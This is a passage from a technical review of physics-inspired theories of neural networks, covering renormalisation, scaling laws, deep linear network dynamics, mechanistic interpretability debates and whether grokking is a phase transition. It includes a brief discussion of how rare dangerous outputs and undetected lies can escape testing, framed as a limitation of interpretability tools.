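To see why, we can write the network's output as f(x) = Σ f_k φ_k(x), where φ_k is the k-th eigenfunction, counting from the strongest. Each term is called a mode. Before training, the coefficient f_k varies randomly with variance λ_k. If the data cannot determine the weak coefficients, they stay random after training and add an unpredictable amount to the output at every training example. This makes the strong modes harder to learn, just as noise in the labels would.

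The variances of independent noises add. Removing a group of weak modes whose eigenvalues sum to δc therefore changes the noise to

κ′ = κ + δc.

Howard and colleagues repeat this step, starting with the weakest modes. Once the removed eigenvalues add up to c, the effective noise is κ + c. The cutoff depends on the data, because they stop when the weakest remaining mode has an eigenvalue equal to the effective noise divided by P. The network learns half of that mode.

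The full derivation uses the replica method to average over training sets. This average couples the strong modes to the weak ones, so Howard and colleagues need two approximations to remove the weak modes. They treat the values of the eigenfunctions at random inputs as independent Gaussian variables, and they remove the modes in groups small enough that they can replace each group's contribution with its average.

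### An example with a power-law spectrum

In many real datasets the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, λ_k = k^(−1−α). For α = 0.5 and noiseless labels, the simple formula with κ = 0 predicts that the network learns all of the infinitely many modes perfectly from only 100 examples.

Renormalisation corrects this. The modes beyond the k-th have eigenvalues that sum to approximately k^(−α)/α, which becomes the effective noise. Setting it equal to Pλ_k gives the cutoff

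k = αP.

With 100 examples, the cutoff is mode 50 and the effective noise is 2/√50, or 0.28. The network then learns 99.7% of mode 1, 92% of mode 10, 50% of mode 50 and 3% of mode 500.

Suppose the target's squared components fall off at the same rate as the eigenvalues. The remaining error comes mostly from the modes beyond the cutoff, so it is also about 0.28. With 10,000 examples, the cutoff moves to mode 5,000 and the error drops to about 0.028. In general, the error is proportional to P^(−α). Power laws like this one, which relate a network's error to the amount of data, are called neural scaling laws. If the labels contain a large, fixed amount of noise, the simple formula gives a slower improvement, P^(−α/(1+α)), which is P^(−1/3) in this example.

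Howard and colleagues call this calculation a heuristic. The effective noise is about as large as the remaining error, which is at the edge of where the approximation works, so the results should only have the right order of magnitude. The exponent does match that of an earlier, more elaborate calculation. Other theorists had found a similar effective noise without renormalisation. The new method adds a sharp rule for which modes to absorb into the noise, and a way to handle eigenfunctions that are not quite Gaussian. In that case the effective noise depends on the input, so the network fits the target more closely for some inputs than for others.

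To be useful for interpretability, a coarse description may have to summarise what it leaves out. An analyst who kept the first 50 modes but left the noise at zero would conclude that the network had learned mode 50 perfectly, when it had learned only half of it. But this method ranks the eigenfunctions of a fixed kernel, so it does not describe feature learning. It also replaces the weak modes with their average effect, which does not bound their effect on an unusual input.

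### Rescaling and universality

Howard and colleagues remove modes but never rescale the ones that remain, so they cannot classify changes to the theory as relevant or irrelevant. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds the rescaling. It starts from the same kind of wide network with a power-law spectrum and introduces a weak interaction of strength U between the modes. This interaction can represent the effect of finite width or a change in the loss function.

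Let Λ be the number of modes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the weakest modes, those with indices from Λ/ℓ to Λ, and then multiply the index of every remaining mode by ℓ so that the indices run up to Λ again. In an ordinary magnet, this would multiply the strength of an interaction by ℓ raised to a fixed power, called its scaling dimension. In the network, there is no single power because the interaction links every mode with every other and the modes form a discrete list. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore calculate a range of powers, which they call a scaling interval.

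In the case they concentrate on, the interval runs from 2α + 1 to 2α + 2. If α = 0.2, removing half the modes multiplies U by between 2.6 and 5.3, so the interaction is relevant. Most of the others in this theory are relevant too, because an interaction can be irrelevant only if it contains inverse powers of the eigenvalues, which give the weakest modes extra weight. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that coarse-graining will eliminate most of a network's interactions, as it does in many physical systems.

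Peraza Coppola and colleagues nevertheless find a kind of universality as the data increase. The process stops when it reaches the modes that the network can learn, and with more data it reaches them sooner. The interaction then has less opportunity to grow. With Λ = 10,000 and α = 0.2, their formulas give:

| P/κ | First learnable mode reached | Factor ℓ | Minimum growth of U |
|---|---|---|---|
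| 1,000 | 316 | 32 | 126 times |
| 10,000 | 2,154 | 4.6 | 9 times |

Two networks with different values of U therefore become more similar as the data increase, and both approach the Gaussian process. This could partly explain why the scaling laws of quite different architectures look alike. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also suggest using renormalisation to transfer hyperparameters. A small dataset and a large one can correspond to different points on the same path, and when they do, settings that work for one should work for the other.

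These results apply to weakly nonlinear networks and to targets whose components fall off quickly enough. A more basic limitation for interpretability is that the networks become alike by approaching the lazy regime, so the result gives little evidence about whether networks that learn rich features also learn the same ones.

### Fisher information as a scale

Bayesian renormalisation measures the distance between two models by how easily they can be distinguished using data. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (2022) treats learning from data as a renormalisation flow in reverse, so that discarding data coarse-grains a model. *Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) develops this into a method based on the Fisher information. After T observations, the uncertainty about the weights in a direction with Fisher eigenvalue μ is about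 1/√(Tμ). With 10,000 observations, this is 0.01 for μ = 1 and 1 for μ = 0.0001. With 100 observations, it is 0.1 and 10. Discarding data therefore erases "sloppy" directions, which have small eigenvalues, long before "stiff" ones, which have large eigenvalues. Berman and colleagues tried the method on a small autoencoder and report that it ranked the weights by their importance to the model, but this does not yet rank features. Their derivation also assumes that a single setting of the weights matches the data best, with Gaussian uncertainty around it, which is generally not true of singular models such as neural networks.

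### The proposed toy model and general tool

None of these schemes can yet list the relevant features of a trained language model. Greenspan and colleagues hope that their proposed toy model and general tool will make this possible. The toy model's artificial data might describe animals, with mammals and birds at one level and individual species at the next. Since the researchers would know the true hierarchy, they could check whether a theory correctly predicts how the network combines fine features into coarse ones. Aryeh Brill, a co-author, has released code that generates hierarchical datasets.

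An analyst could use the general tool to examine real networks at different levels of detail. One possible design treats the network's activations as a graph and coarse-grains it like a lattice of spins. Another groups inputs that lead to the same predictions about what comes next. In February 2026 both the toy model and the tool were still sketches, and Greenspan and colleagues acknowledged that the tool might need too much computation for the largest models. They expect to begin by studying renormalisation-like behaviour in existing tools.

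They also list four reasons why removing fine features could damage an output that the scheme should preserve. The scale may not match the network's own hierarchy, the cutoff may be at the wrong level, or the measure of relevance may be too crude for the computation. A removed feature may also be dangerously irrelevant, meaning that it shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

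The mean-field magnet shows how this can happen. Near its transition, apart from a constant, the free energy per spin is approximately

f(m) = (T − J)m²/2 + um⁴,

with u = T/12. Below T = J, the first term favours ever larger values of m, and only the second term limits them. The minimum is at m² = (J − T)/4u, which gives m = 0.17 at T = 0.99J, as before. In a magnet with more than four dimensions, coarse-graining makes u smaller at every step, so u is irrelevant and seems safe to drop. But making u a hundred times smaller, with everything else fixed, makes m ten times larger. With u = 0 the formula has no minimum at all.

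A network could contain something similar, such as a weak feature that prevents a strong one from growing too large. A ranking by size would discard the weak feature, and the mistake might not show until an input activated the strong one to an unusual degree. Greenspan and colleagues respond that researchers need to choose outputs sensitive to such features, and accept that a worst-case guarantee may be impossible for some networks.

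## The case for explaining mechanisms rather than statistics

Ensembles, mean-field theory and renormalisation all replace many details with a few aggregate quantities. This works for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable. Many interpretability researchers think a trained network is more like a clock, whose parts have different jobs, so the average properties of those parts would not explain how it works.

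### Parts with different jobs

The induction circuit depends on attention heads with different functions, so an average over them would not describe any of them. The circuit can also be hard to detect in aggregate statistics. In the susceptibility analysis by Baker and colleagues, the component that separated the circuit's heads from the others explained less than 2% of the variance in each layer, so a researcher who kept only the largest component would have missed the circuit.

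In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field partly by a related requirement, that a mechanistic explanation follow the process from input to output without gaps. They contrast this with statistical explanations, such as attributing ice cream sales to their correlation with temperature, and with explanations that appeal to a general law. They also require the explanation to refer to things that really exist in the network, and suggest that an earlier account of grokking fails this test because it relies on a hypothetical "efficiency" of competing circuits. Free energy plays a similar role in singular learning theory, so it could face the same objection.

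By this standard, an explanation must make correct predictions, and its steps must match the network's intermediate activations. An explanation of the counting transformers that Cui and colleagues trained could predict almost every answer and still describe the wrong one of the two algorithms.

Physicists can reply that mean-field theory allows neurons to differ. As Simon and colleagues explain, it describes the whole population of neurons by a probability distribution, and groups of neurons can specialise in different features. A distribution with three peaks, for example, can represent three kinds of neuron. This works less well when a single neuron or head performs a task alone, because there is no group to average over.

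The two sides agree more than the clock comparison suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a principle from Dmitry Vaintrob, who co-wrote the scale-aware paper, that researchers can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that the researcher must choose how to measure precision. Both sides therefore expect an explanation to leave things out, but mechanists want what remains to be a chain of causes.

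### Sudden change with only two weights

Phase transitions can explain how abilities appear suddenly, which seems to give the physicists an advantage, but a network can also change suddenly without having many interacting parts.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed this for deep linear networks. These networks have no nonlinear function between layers, so the output is linear in the input. Training is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent pairs of patterns, or modes, each with a strength s called its singular value. If the inputs were names of species and the outputs their properties, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

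Take a network with two layers, and suppose that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode evolves separately. It depends on one effective weight u in the lower layer and one effective weight v in the upper layer. The network has learned the mode to a strength a = uv, and its contribution to the loss is ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

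τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv),

where the time constant τ is shorter for a larger learning rate. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so if both are close to zero, both hardly move. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

To solve this, consider the ratio of what the network has learned to what remains, a/(s − a). Differentiating it shows that it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. If a starts at a₀, then

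a/(s − a) = [a₀/(s − a₀)] exp(2st/τ).

The mode is half learned when this ratio equals one, which happens at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of a mode of strength 3 at 1.33τ and half of a mode of strength 1 at 3.45τ. At 2τ, it has learned 98% of the stronger mode and 5% of the weaker. The loss therefore drops, stays nearly level, and then drops again.

Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait but not the change itself:

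| Initial strength a₀ | Strength 3 half learned | Strength 1 half learned | Time for strength 3 to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.33τ | 3.45τ | 0.73τ |
| 0.000001 | 2.49τ | 6.91τ | 0.73τ |
| 0.000000001 | 3.64τ | 10.36τ | 0.73τ |

As a₀ approaches zero, each rise takes a vanishing share of the training time, so the learning curve approaches a staircase. The steps become sharp as the initial weights shrink, even with one weight per layer, whereas a phase transition becomes sharp as the number of parts grows. The staircase requires more than one layer of weights. With a single layer starting at zero, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode would be half learned at 0.69τ regardless of its strength.

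Saxe and colleagues noted that simulations of nonlinear networks show similar plateaus and rapid drops. However, the exact solution depends on the simple inputs and the alignment of the initial weights. *Neural networks* (2023) calls an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure a gold standard for the theory, and says it is difficult to achieve for nonlinear networks.

Simon and colleagues treat this result as compatible with physics. They count deep linear networks among their best evidence for a theory of deep learning, and compare such solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. They also cite evidence that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

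### Assembling a circuit one neuron at a time

Linear networks cannot do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can represent each number as an angle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. Suppose the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the true sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. If another part of the network does the same with angles five times as large, the two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. This works only if the parts multiply the angles by different numbers, called frequencies.

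*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), by Daniel Kunin and colleagues, presents a theory of how such parts form in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. The theory covers linear networks, a simplified attention layer and modular addition. Every neuron starts out dormant, meaning its weights are so small that it contributes almost nothing to the output. Training pulls each neuron towards directions that would reduce the remaining error, and the neuron with the strongest pull becomes active.

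A small calculation shows how one neuron can get so far ahead. Suppose a neuron squares its input, so its contribution to the output scales as the cube of the overall size r of its weights. While r is small, gradient descent gives dr/dt = cr², where c measures how well the neuron's contribution matches the remaining error. If c stays constant, the solution is

r = r₀/(1 − cr₀t).

With c = 1 and r₀ = 0.01, r is only 0.02 at t = 50 and 0.1 at t = 90, but it reaches 1 at t = 99. A neuron with the same initial size and c = 0.9 has only reached 0.09 by then, so a 10% lower c has left it about one eleventh the size. The formula stops applying when the larger neuron begins to reduce the error.

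The large neuron has now changed the error that the others respond to. The dormant neurons adjust, and the process repeats until the network has assembled the circuit. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Kunin and colleagues found that single neurons make such jumps when a network learns modular addition, and that each jump adds a piece of the known Fourier mechanism. Between jumps, the network stays near a saddle, a point where the slope of the loss is zero but moving in some directions lowers the loss and moving in others raises it.

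*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also uses a small-weight approximation for modular addition in two-layer networks. The approximation omits higher-order terms, but experiments with squaring neurons indicate that the leading terms are enough for the network to generalise.

### When a network behaves like a gas or a clock

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence, which they trace to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is Different". In thermodynamic emergence, order arises from the interactions of many similar particles, often at a phase transition. In mechanism-based emergence, a few precise pieces form locally and combine, like the parts of a clock. Greenspan and colleagues place most of the physics literature on neural networks in the first group, and the work of Saxe, Kunin and their colleagues in the second.

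They reply to the mechanists that the two views are compatible. A mechanism may be the ideal result of an interpretation, and coarse-graining may be a way to reach it by removing the microscopic detail around it. This is plausible for a circuit obscured by noise, but the coarse-graining must keep the right parts. A method that ranks parts by variance might have discarded the induction circuit.

They also argue that the clockwork picture applies mainly to simple tasks and early training. In larger networks, the jumps of single neurons mix with noisy effects that involve many neurons at once. They cite work by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues in which modular addition with different initial conditions produced collective behaviour instead of single-neuron jumps, so the same task can produce either kind of emergence.

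The initial weights strongly affect how the linear network learns. The network's equations keep u² − v² constant during training. If u starts at 2 and v at 0, the mode's initial strength is zero, close to its value in the earlier example, but v grows immediately, without a plateau. Greenspan and colleagues cite a related result by Clémentine Dominé and colleagues, who found that a large enough difference in scale between two layers can result in only one of them effectively learning.

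Whether a large language model is closer to a gas or a clock is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ between parts of the model and stages of training. Hoogland and colleagues found stages in the training of small language models, which Greenspan and colleagues interpret as approximate movement from saddle to saddle early in training. This is some evidence for the clockwork picture outside toy tasks, but not in large models.

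### Rare behaviour

Even an accurate theory of typical behaviour could miss the behaviour that matters most for safety. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a million. A billion requests would produce about 1,000 failures, but a random sample of 20,000 would have only a 2% chance of containing one. If each failure raised the loss by 10, the average loss would rise by 0.00001. An attacker would search for requests that trigger failures instead of sampling at random.

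A mechanist hopes to find the part of the network that produces the failure and work out what triggers it. But researchers often test mechanistic explanations on averages too, which can hide the failures on individual examples that Sharkey and colleagues pointed out.

Statistical physics can also estimate the probability of some rare events. For the mean-field magnet with 100 spins at T = 1.2J, the free energy implies that a magnetisation of 0.71 is roughly a thousandth as likely as zero. The calculation is easy because the rare state differs from the typical one in the order parameter, which is the magnetisation. But if a neural network fails only when its input contains a particular phrase, a researcher may not know which quantity to measure.

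Simon and colleagues answer mainly by offering to support mechanistic work. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions, that circuits occupy identifiable components, that each is active on few inputs, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. A mathematical theory could establish when these assumptions hold. That would make mechanistic explanations more reliable, but the theory alone would not be enough to find a network's rare failures.

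Greenspan and colleagues address the problem more directly by proposing a bound on dropped features, which would work without anyone having to discover the dangerous change first. They think even an approximate or unproven separation of scales could help limit how much dangerous behaviour is hidden in small interactions. This is the physicists' best reply on safety, but it is still a plan, and their own warning about dangerously irrelevant features supports the critics.

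### Whether interpretability needs a full theory

Other researchers doubt that interpretability needs a complete theory of either kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out this pragmatic position in late 2025, and they judge a method by its results on concrete tasks. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between this pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular cases, and an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory science.

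Suppose a company wants to detect when its model is lying. On the pragmatic view, a monitor derived from renormalisation is better than a simple linear probe only if it catches more lies or costs less, however elegant its derivation. The history of SAEs gives this view some support, since they have an attractive theory but are not the best tool for controlling a model.

Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful. Scaling laws help companies decide how to divide computing power between model size and data. Theorists have also worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. These successes meet the pragmatic standard, but they concern training models, so they are weaker evidence that the theory will help to interpret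 them. Simon and colleagues also expect that building up to a theory of language models will take a long time.

Greenspan and colleagues object to judging tools by performance for a different reason. Current tools aim for accurate reconstruction or readable features, but achieving either aim doesn't show what the tool has missed. A lie detector that catches 99 of 100 test lies may still miss a kind of lie that was not in the test. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how closely future failures will resemble the cases already tested. The pragmatic approach will probably bring results sooner if the resemblance is close. Otherwise, good test results could be misleading, but the theory needed for the new cases does not yet exist.

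### Whether people can understand what networks learn

The mechanists' programme also rests on an unproved assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have yet to define the class of systems precisely, and they offer no argument that either form is true.

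The assumption would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect the output but which no human could understand. Networks also sometimes memorise answers or use collections of unreliable rules, and there may be no neat algorithm behind such behaviour. The weak form may not be enough for safety, because a rare dangerous behaviour could belong to the part that nobody understands.

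Learning mechanics depends less on this assumption. A law for how the loss falls with more data can hold even if the network's concepts are incomprehensible. But Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to explain meaning by itself. They point out how hard it would be to write a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, which is the kind of difficulty that led people to train networks.

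The renormalisation programme falls somewhere in between. People could bound the dropped features without understanding them, but would still have to interpret the ones that remain. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that even a coarse description of a network may need very many dimensions. A theory could correctly identify a million relevant features, which would be too many for anyone to read through.

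## Are sudden changes in training phase transitions?

Grokking is the best-studied sudden change in training. A network first fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, then starts to get the new ones right long after its training error has vanished. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular addition, and many researchers have since called it a phase transition. If they are right, physicists' theory of phase transitions could help predict when a circuit forms, but the theory may add little if grokking is only a fast, smooth improvement.

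### What would count as a phase transition

A phase transition must sharpen as the system grows, so to test for one, researchers choose a size to increase, a control parameter to vary and an order parameter to measure. A smooth crossover may also steepen at first, but it stays gradual however large the system gets.

A first-order transition also involves coexistence. At T = 0.8J and zero field, the mean-field magnet has a magnetisation of about +0.71 in some copies and −0.71 in others. A histogram of magnetisation over many copies therefore has two peaks, and a smaller fraction of copies falls between them as the magnet grows.

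At a continuous transition the histogram has no such gap, and measured quantities follow power laws. Just below T = J, the magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance from the transition, so four times the distance gives about twice the magnetisation. The power, here 1/2, is called a critical exponent. Physicists write α for the exponent of the heat capacity, β for the order parameter and γ for the susceptibility. Near a continuous transition these should satisfy α + 2β + γ = 2, so measuring all three provides a further check.

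Studies of grokking have varied the noise, the amount of data and the training time, so they do not all test the same claim. Training time is the most awkward choice because a network in the middle of training is still changing, whereas a physicist can change a magnet's temperature slowly and wait for it to reach equilibrium.

### A mixed phase in two-layer networks

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, developed a first-order account of grokking by studying networks at equilibrium.

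In their first task, a teacher with a hidden direction w\* labels random Gaussian inputs x with

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z = w\*·x.

The student is a two-layer network with N hidden neurons. The order parameter is Φ = w·w\*, the overlap of a single neuron's weights with the teacher's. When the number of input dimensions d is large, the probability of Φ is proportional to exp(−d s(Φ)), just as the probability of a magnetisation depends on exp(−Nf/T). One term in s favours small weights. The other favours weights that reduce the network's remaining error, and its strength is proportional to

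u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN).

Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the noise level, and σ_a² sets the typical size of the output weights. Halving σ² therefore raises u as much as doubling n.

When u is small, every neuron fluctuates around Φ = 0. For ε = −0.3, two more minima, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become as deep as the one at 0 when u ≈ 30.2. The neurons do not all move there at once, because when some line up with the teacher, the error falls, which reduces the benefit of the others lining up too. Rubin and colleagues compare this with water vapour under compression, with the remaining error corresponding to the pressure. When some vapour condenses into droplets, the pressure drops, so the rest stays vapour until the volume shrinks further.

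In the resulting mixed phase, some neurons have Φ near ±1 and the rest stay around zero. A neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum w·x before the nonlinear function, then follows a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian. With still more data or less noise, only the neurons that match the teacher remain.

Rubin and colleagues checked this on 200 trained networks, starting from d = 150, N = 700 and n = 3,000. At these settings, u reaches 30.2 at σ² ≈ 0.18, about where the networks began to learn the cubic part of the target. The change became sharper as they scaled up the network and the data together. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would have needed about half a million.

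This is good evidence for a first-order transition, with phases coexisting among the neurons of one network. The evidence is weaker for the second task, modular addition, where Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically but did not train networks in the main experiments. They found a mixed phase as σ² fell from 0.227 to 0.175, and the remaining error dropped by 30% over that range. They had to add an unusual penalty on large weights to keep the Fourier frequencies independent, although an approximate analysis with a more natural penalty gave similar results.

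The account also leaves out the delay for which grokking is best known. It describes equilibrium, so it doesn't include training time, and it replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and show separately that the cubic model does grok. Their theory explains why a feature can appear abruptly as the amount of data increases, but not why a network that has already fitted its training data takes so long to find the feature.

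### Testing whether grokking sharpens with size

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a series of tests that could show that grokking is not a phase transition. They trained a small transformer with a fixed architecture to add numbers modulo a prime p. They treated p as the system size, because changing the width would change the network itself. They used the fraction f of all p² sums in the training set as the control parameter.

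Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal representation is. They collected activations on sums outside the training set, found the principal directions of variation, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the variance along the top five directions to the variance along all the others. A network that represents numbers with a few Fourier frequencies concentrates its variance in a few directions, so this ratio is large.

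One of the tests uses a quantity based on the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets average over runs. U is 2/3 if every run gives the same m, and 0 if m has a Gaussian distribution around zero. If most runs are near zero and a few are far away, U is negative. At a transition U should be the same for all large sizes, so the curves of U against f should cross at one point.

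Bi and colleagues first tested 13 primes from 53 to 251, then six primes from 149 to 397 with closely spaced training fractions. Each condition had 50 runs.

| Test | Expected at a transition | First set | Closer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing of the U curves | One shared fraction f | 0.39, with a spread of 0.057 | 0.418, with a spread of 0.019 |
| Largest variation between runs | Keeps growing with p | Growth fits better than levelling off | Growth fits much better |
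| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | Clearly negative if first-order | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| Two peaks among runs | Present if first-order | – | None |

The order parameter also changed more steeply for larger primes. This is the best evidence so far that grokking on modular addition sharpens as a phase transition should. The kind of transition is still unclear, because the negative U suggests a first-order transition but the single peak is evidence against one.

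The evidence is limited because the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest, and Bi and colleagues compared growth with only one formula for levelling off. U also depends on where m is set to zero, which is arbitrary for this ratio. Counting the top three directions instead of five did not change the conclusion, but counting ten weakened it. Because m describes the network late in training, the result concerns how much data the network needs and does not show that the change within a training run becomes sharper.

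In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), Ping Wang studied the gradients during training by assigning the weights to the nodes of an artificial random graph. Whenever an entry of the gradient was unusually large, part of it spread to the neighbouring nodes, where it could set off further spreading, called an avalanche. The size of the largest avalanche grew roughly as N^D, where N is the number of weights. For random, unrelated gradients, D is 1, so doubling N doubles the size of the largest avalanche.

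In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) found that D fell from 1.12 to 0.92 on modular addition, which shows grokking. On XOR, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as the networks learned. XOR has only four possible inputs and no separate test examples, so this was not delayed generalisation, as Wang acknowledges. He suggests that both tasks approach the same critical state from opposite sides, but D may simply depend on the task.

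D does seem to have some link with grokking, since it stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked and differed between grokking and non-grokking runs 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before test accuracy rose. But Wang calculates D by comparing networks of different sizes, so it has no value at a single size and can't be used to test whether the change sharpens as networks grow. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) covers larger models, but it uses only three values of weight decay at each size, too few for a full finite-size test.

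### Critical exponents from merged neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, go further and treat grokking as a critical point with measurable exponents. They trained 30 two-layer networks with 500 neurons each on addition modulo 97, using half of all possible sums. Every run reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. Their order parameter S is the sum of the squared weights. In their analogy, training time corresponds to inverse temperature, weight decay to an external field, and variation between runs to thermal fluctuations.

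Since neurons have no natural neighbours to merge, Chen and colleagues calculated a coupling between every pair of neurons from the second derivative of the loss. The coupling is large when two neurons respond to the same inputs and have similar output weights. They arranged the neurons in a line with strongly coupled ones close together, merged adjacent pairs, and added up the couplings between the resulting blocks.

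They summarised each set of couplings by two numbers, the average strength between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours. They then fitted a 2 × 2 matrix that predicts how changes in these two numbers carry over to the merged network. Its eigenvalues are 1.571 and −1.616. Because each step merges two neurons, the logarithms of their sizes to base 2 give the growth rates y_h = 0.65 for the field and y_t = 0.69 for the temperature. Standard formulas for a one-dimensional chain then give all five exponents:

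α = 2 − 1/y_t, β = (1 − y_h)/y_t, γ = (2y_h − 1)/y_t, ν = 1/y_t, δ = y_h/(1 − y_h).

Chen and colleagues also estimated each exponent directly from the training runs.

| Exponent | Direct measurement | Direct value | Value from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Variation in the loss before the transition | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| β | Change in S after the transition | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| γ | Variation in S after the transition | 0.480 | 0.438 |
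| ν | How closely runs agree on the time of grokking as p grows | 1.400 | 1.444 |
| δ | Response of S to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 |

The two columns agree within 10%, and the direct values give α + 2β + γ = 2.12, close to the expected 2, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

One problem is where to place the transition. Chen and colleagues put it at epoch 145, where average test accuracy rises fastest, but the variation in S peaks at epoch 118. In a magnet, the susceptibility peak would mark the transition. The fitted exponents depend heavily on this choice because distances are measured from the transition. The measured fall in variation between epochs 153 and 171 gives γ = 0.48 if the transition is at 145, but about 1.4 if it is at 118. The fits for α, β and γ also each cover only about a threefold range of distances, over which many curves resemble a power law. The value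 of β comes from epochs 180 to 256, when nearly all the runs had finished grokking.

The merging calculation has problems too. It fits six numbers to 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but only five combinations contribute much to the fit. One eigenvalue is negative, which means that a small deviation changes sign each time the neurons merge. Chen and colleagues attribute this to keeping only two couplings and use the eigenvalue's absolute value. The two eigenvalues are also almost equal in size, so a single number nearly determines all five predictions. Chen and colleagues did not check whether a random order of neurons would give different exponents.

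The line of neurons is not much like a physical chain, either. The closest 2.5% of pairs have couplings only 2.1 times as strong as the farthest 2.5%. The formula that links ν to α assumes short-range interactions, but these couplings extend along the whole line.

Treating time as temperature is a further assumption. Chen and colleagues accept that their runs are not samples from an equilibrium ensemble. They also take a weight decay of 15 as the critical value because they trained with it, not because they found a transition there. Their most convincing evidence, which does not depend on merging, comes from 350 further runs with seven different values of the modulus p. The timing of grokking varied less between runs as p grew, and the accuracy curves nearly coincided after rescaling.

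### Whether both accounts can be right

A first-order transition does not normally have critical exponents. As Hagstrom and Levin (2021) explain in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, the two valleys of the free energy swap depth at such a transition without changing shape, so fluctuations stay finite.

But a system can stay in the old valley long after another has become deeper, as diamond does at room temperature. This is called metastability, and it ends at the spinodal, where the old valley disappears. Suppose a mean-field magnet at T = 0.8J starts with a magnetisation of 0.71, and the field h slowly turns negative. The other valley becomes deeper as soon as h drops below zero, but the old one survives until h = −0.062J. As the old valley flattens, fluctuations grow by a power law, much as they do at a continuous transition.

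Loscar, Ferrero and colleagues (2008), in *Non-equilibrium Characterization of Spinodal Points using Short Time Dynamics*, give the mean-field exponents at the spinodal as α = β = γ = 1/2 and δ = 2. The direct values in the table are 0.549, 0.545, 0.480 and 2.001. The value of ν also roughly fits if p is a number of parts rather than a length. With N parts, the barrier at a small distance τ from the spinodal is proportional to Nτ^(3/2), so the transition's width shrinks as N^(−2/3). This corresponds to ν = 1.5, and the measured value is 1.4.

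Both accounts could therefore be true. More data or less noise would make the generalising phase better, as in the theory of Rubin and colleagues, but a network in training would stay in the memorising phase until that phase's valley had almost disappeared. The exponents would then describe how the memorising phase stops being metastable.

This comparison is only suggestive, and Chen and colleagues do not make it. The spinodal exponents describe the old phase before it disappears, but β and γ come from after the supposed transition. The doubts about the fits also apply here.

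Hysteresis would be better evidence of a phase transition. If grokking is a first-order transition, a network that has grokked should keep its solution for a while when researchers move the control parameter back past the point where it grokked. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that hysteresis causes the delay in grokking, because a network stays in a low-accuracy phase until the noise in SGD carries it over a barrier. The paper reports that deliberately trapping networks in such a phase reproduces the main signs of grokking. It also cites earlier work that found no entropy barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, so whether there is a barrier remains disputed.

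### Explanations without a transition

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that groks modular addition, and found that it changed internally much more gradually than its test accuracy did. They knew which Fourier frequencies the final network used, so they could measure how well those frequencies alone predicted the answers at each point in training. This measure improved steadily while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy rose later, as weight decay removed the parts of the network that had memorised the training set.

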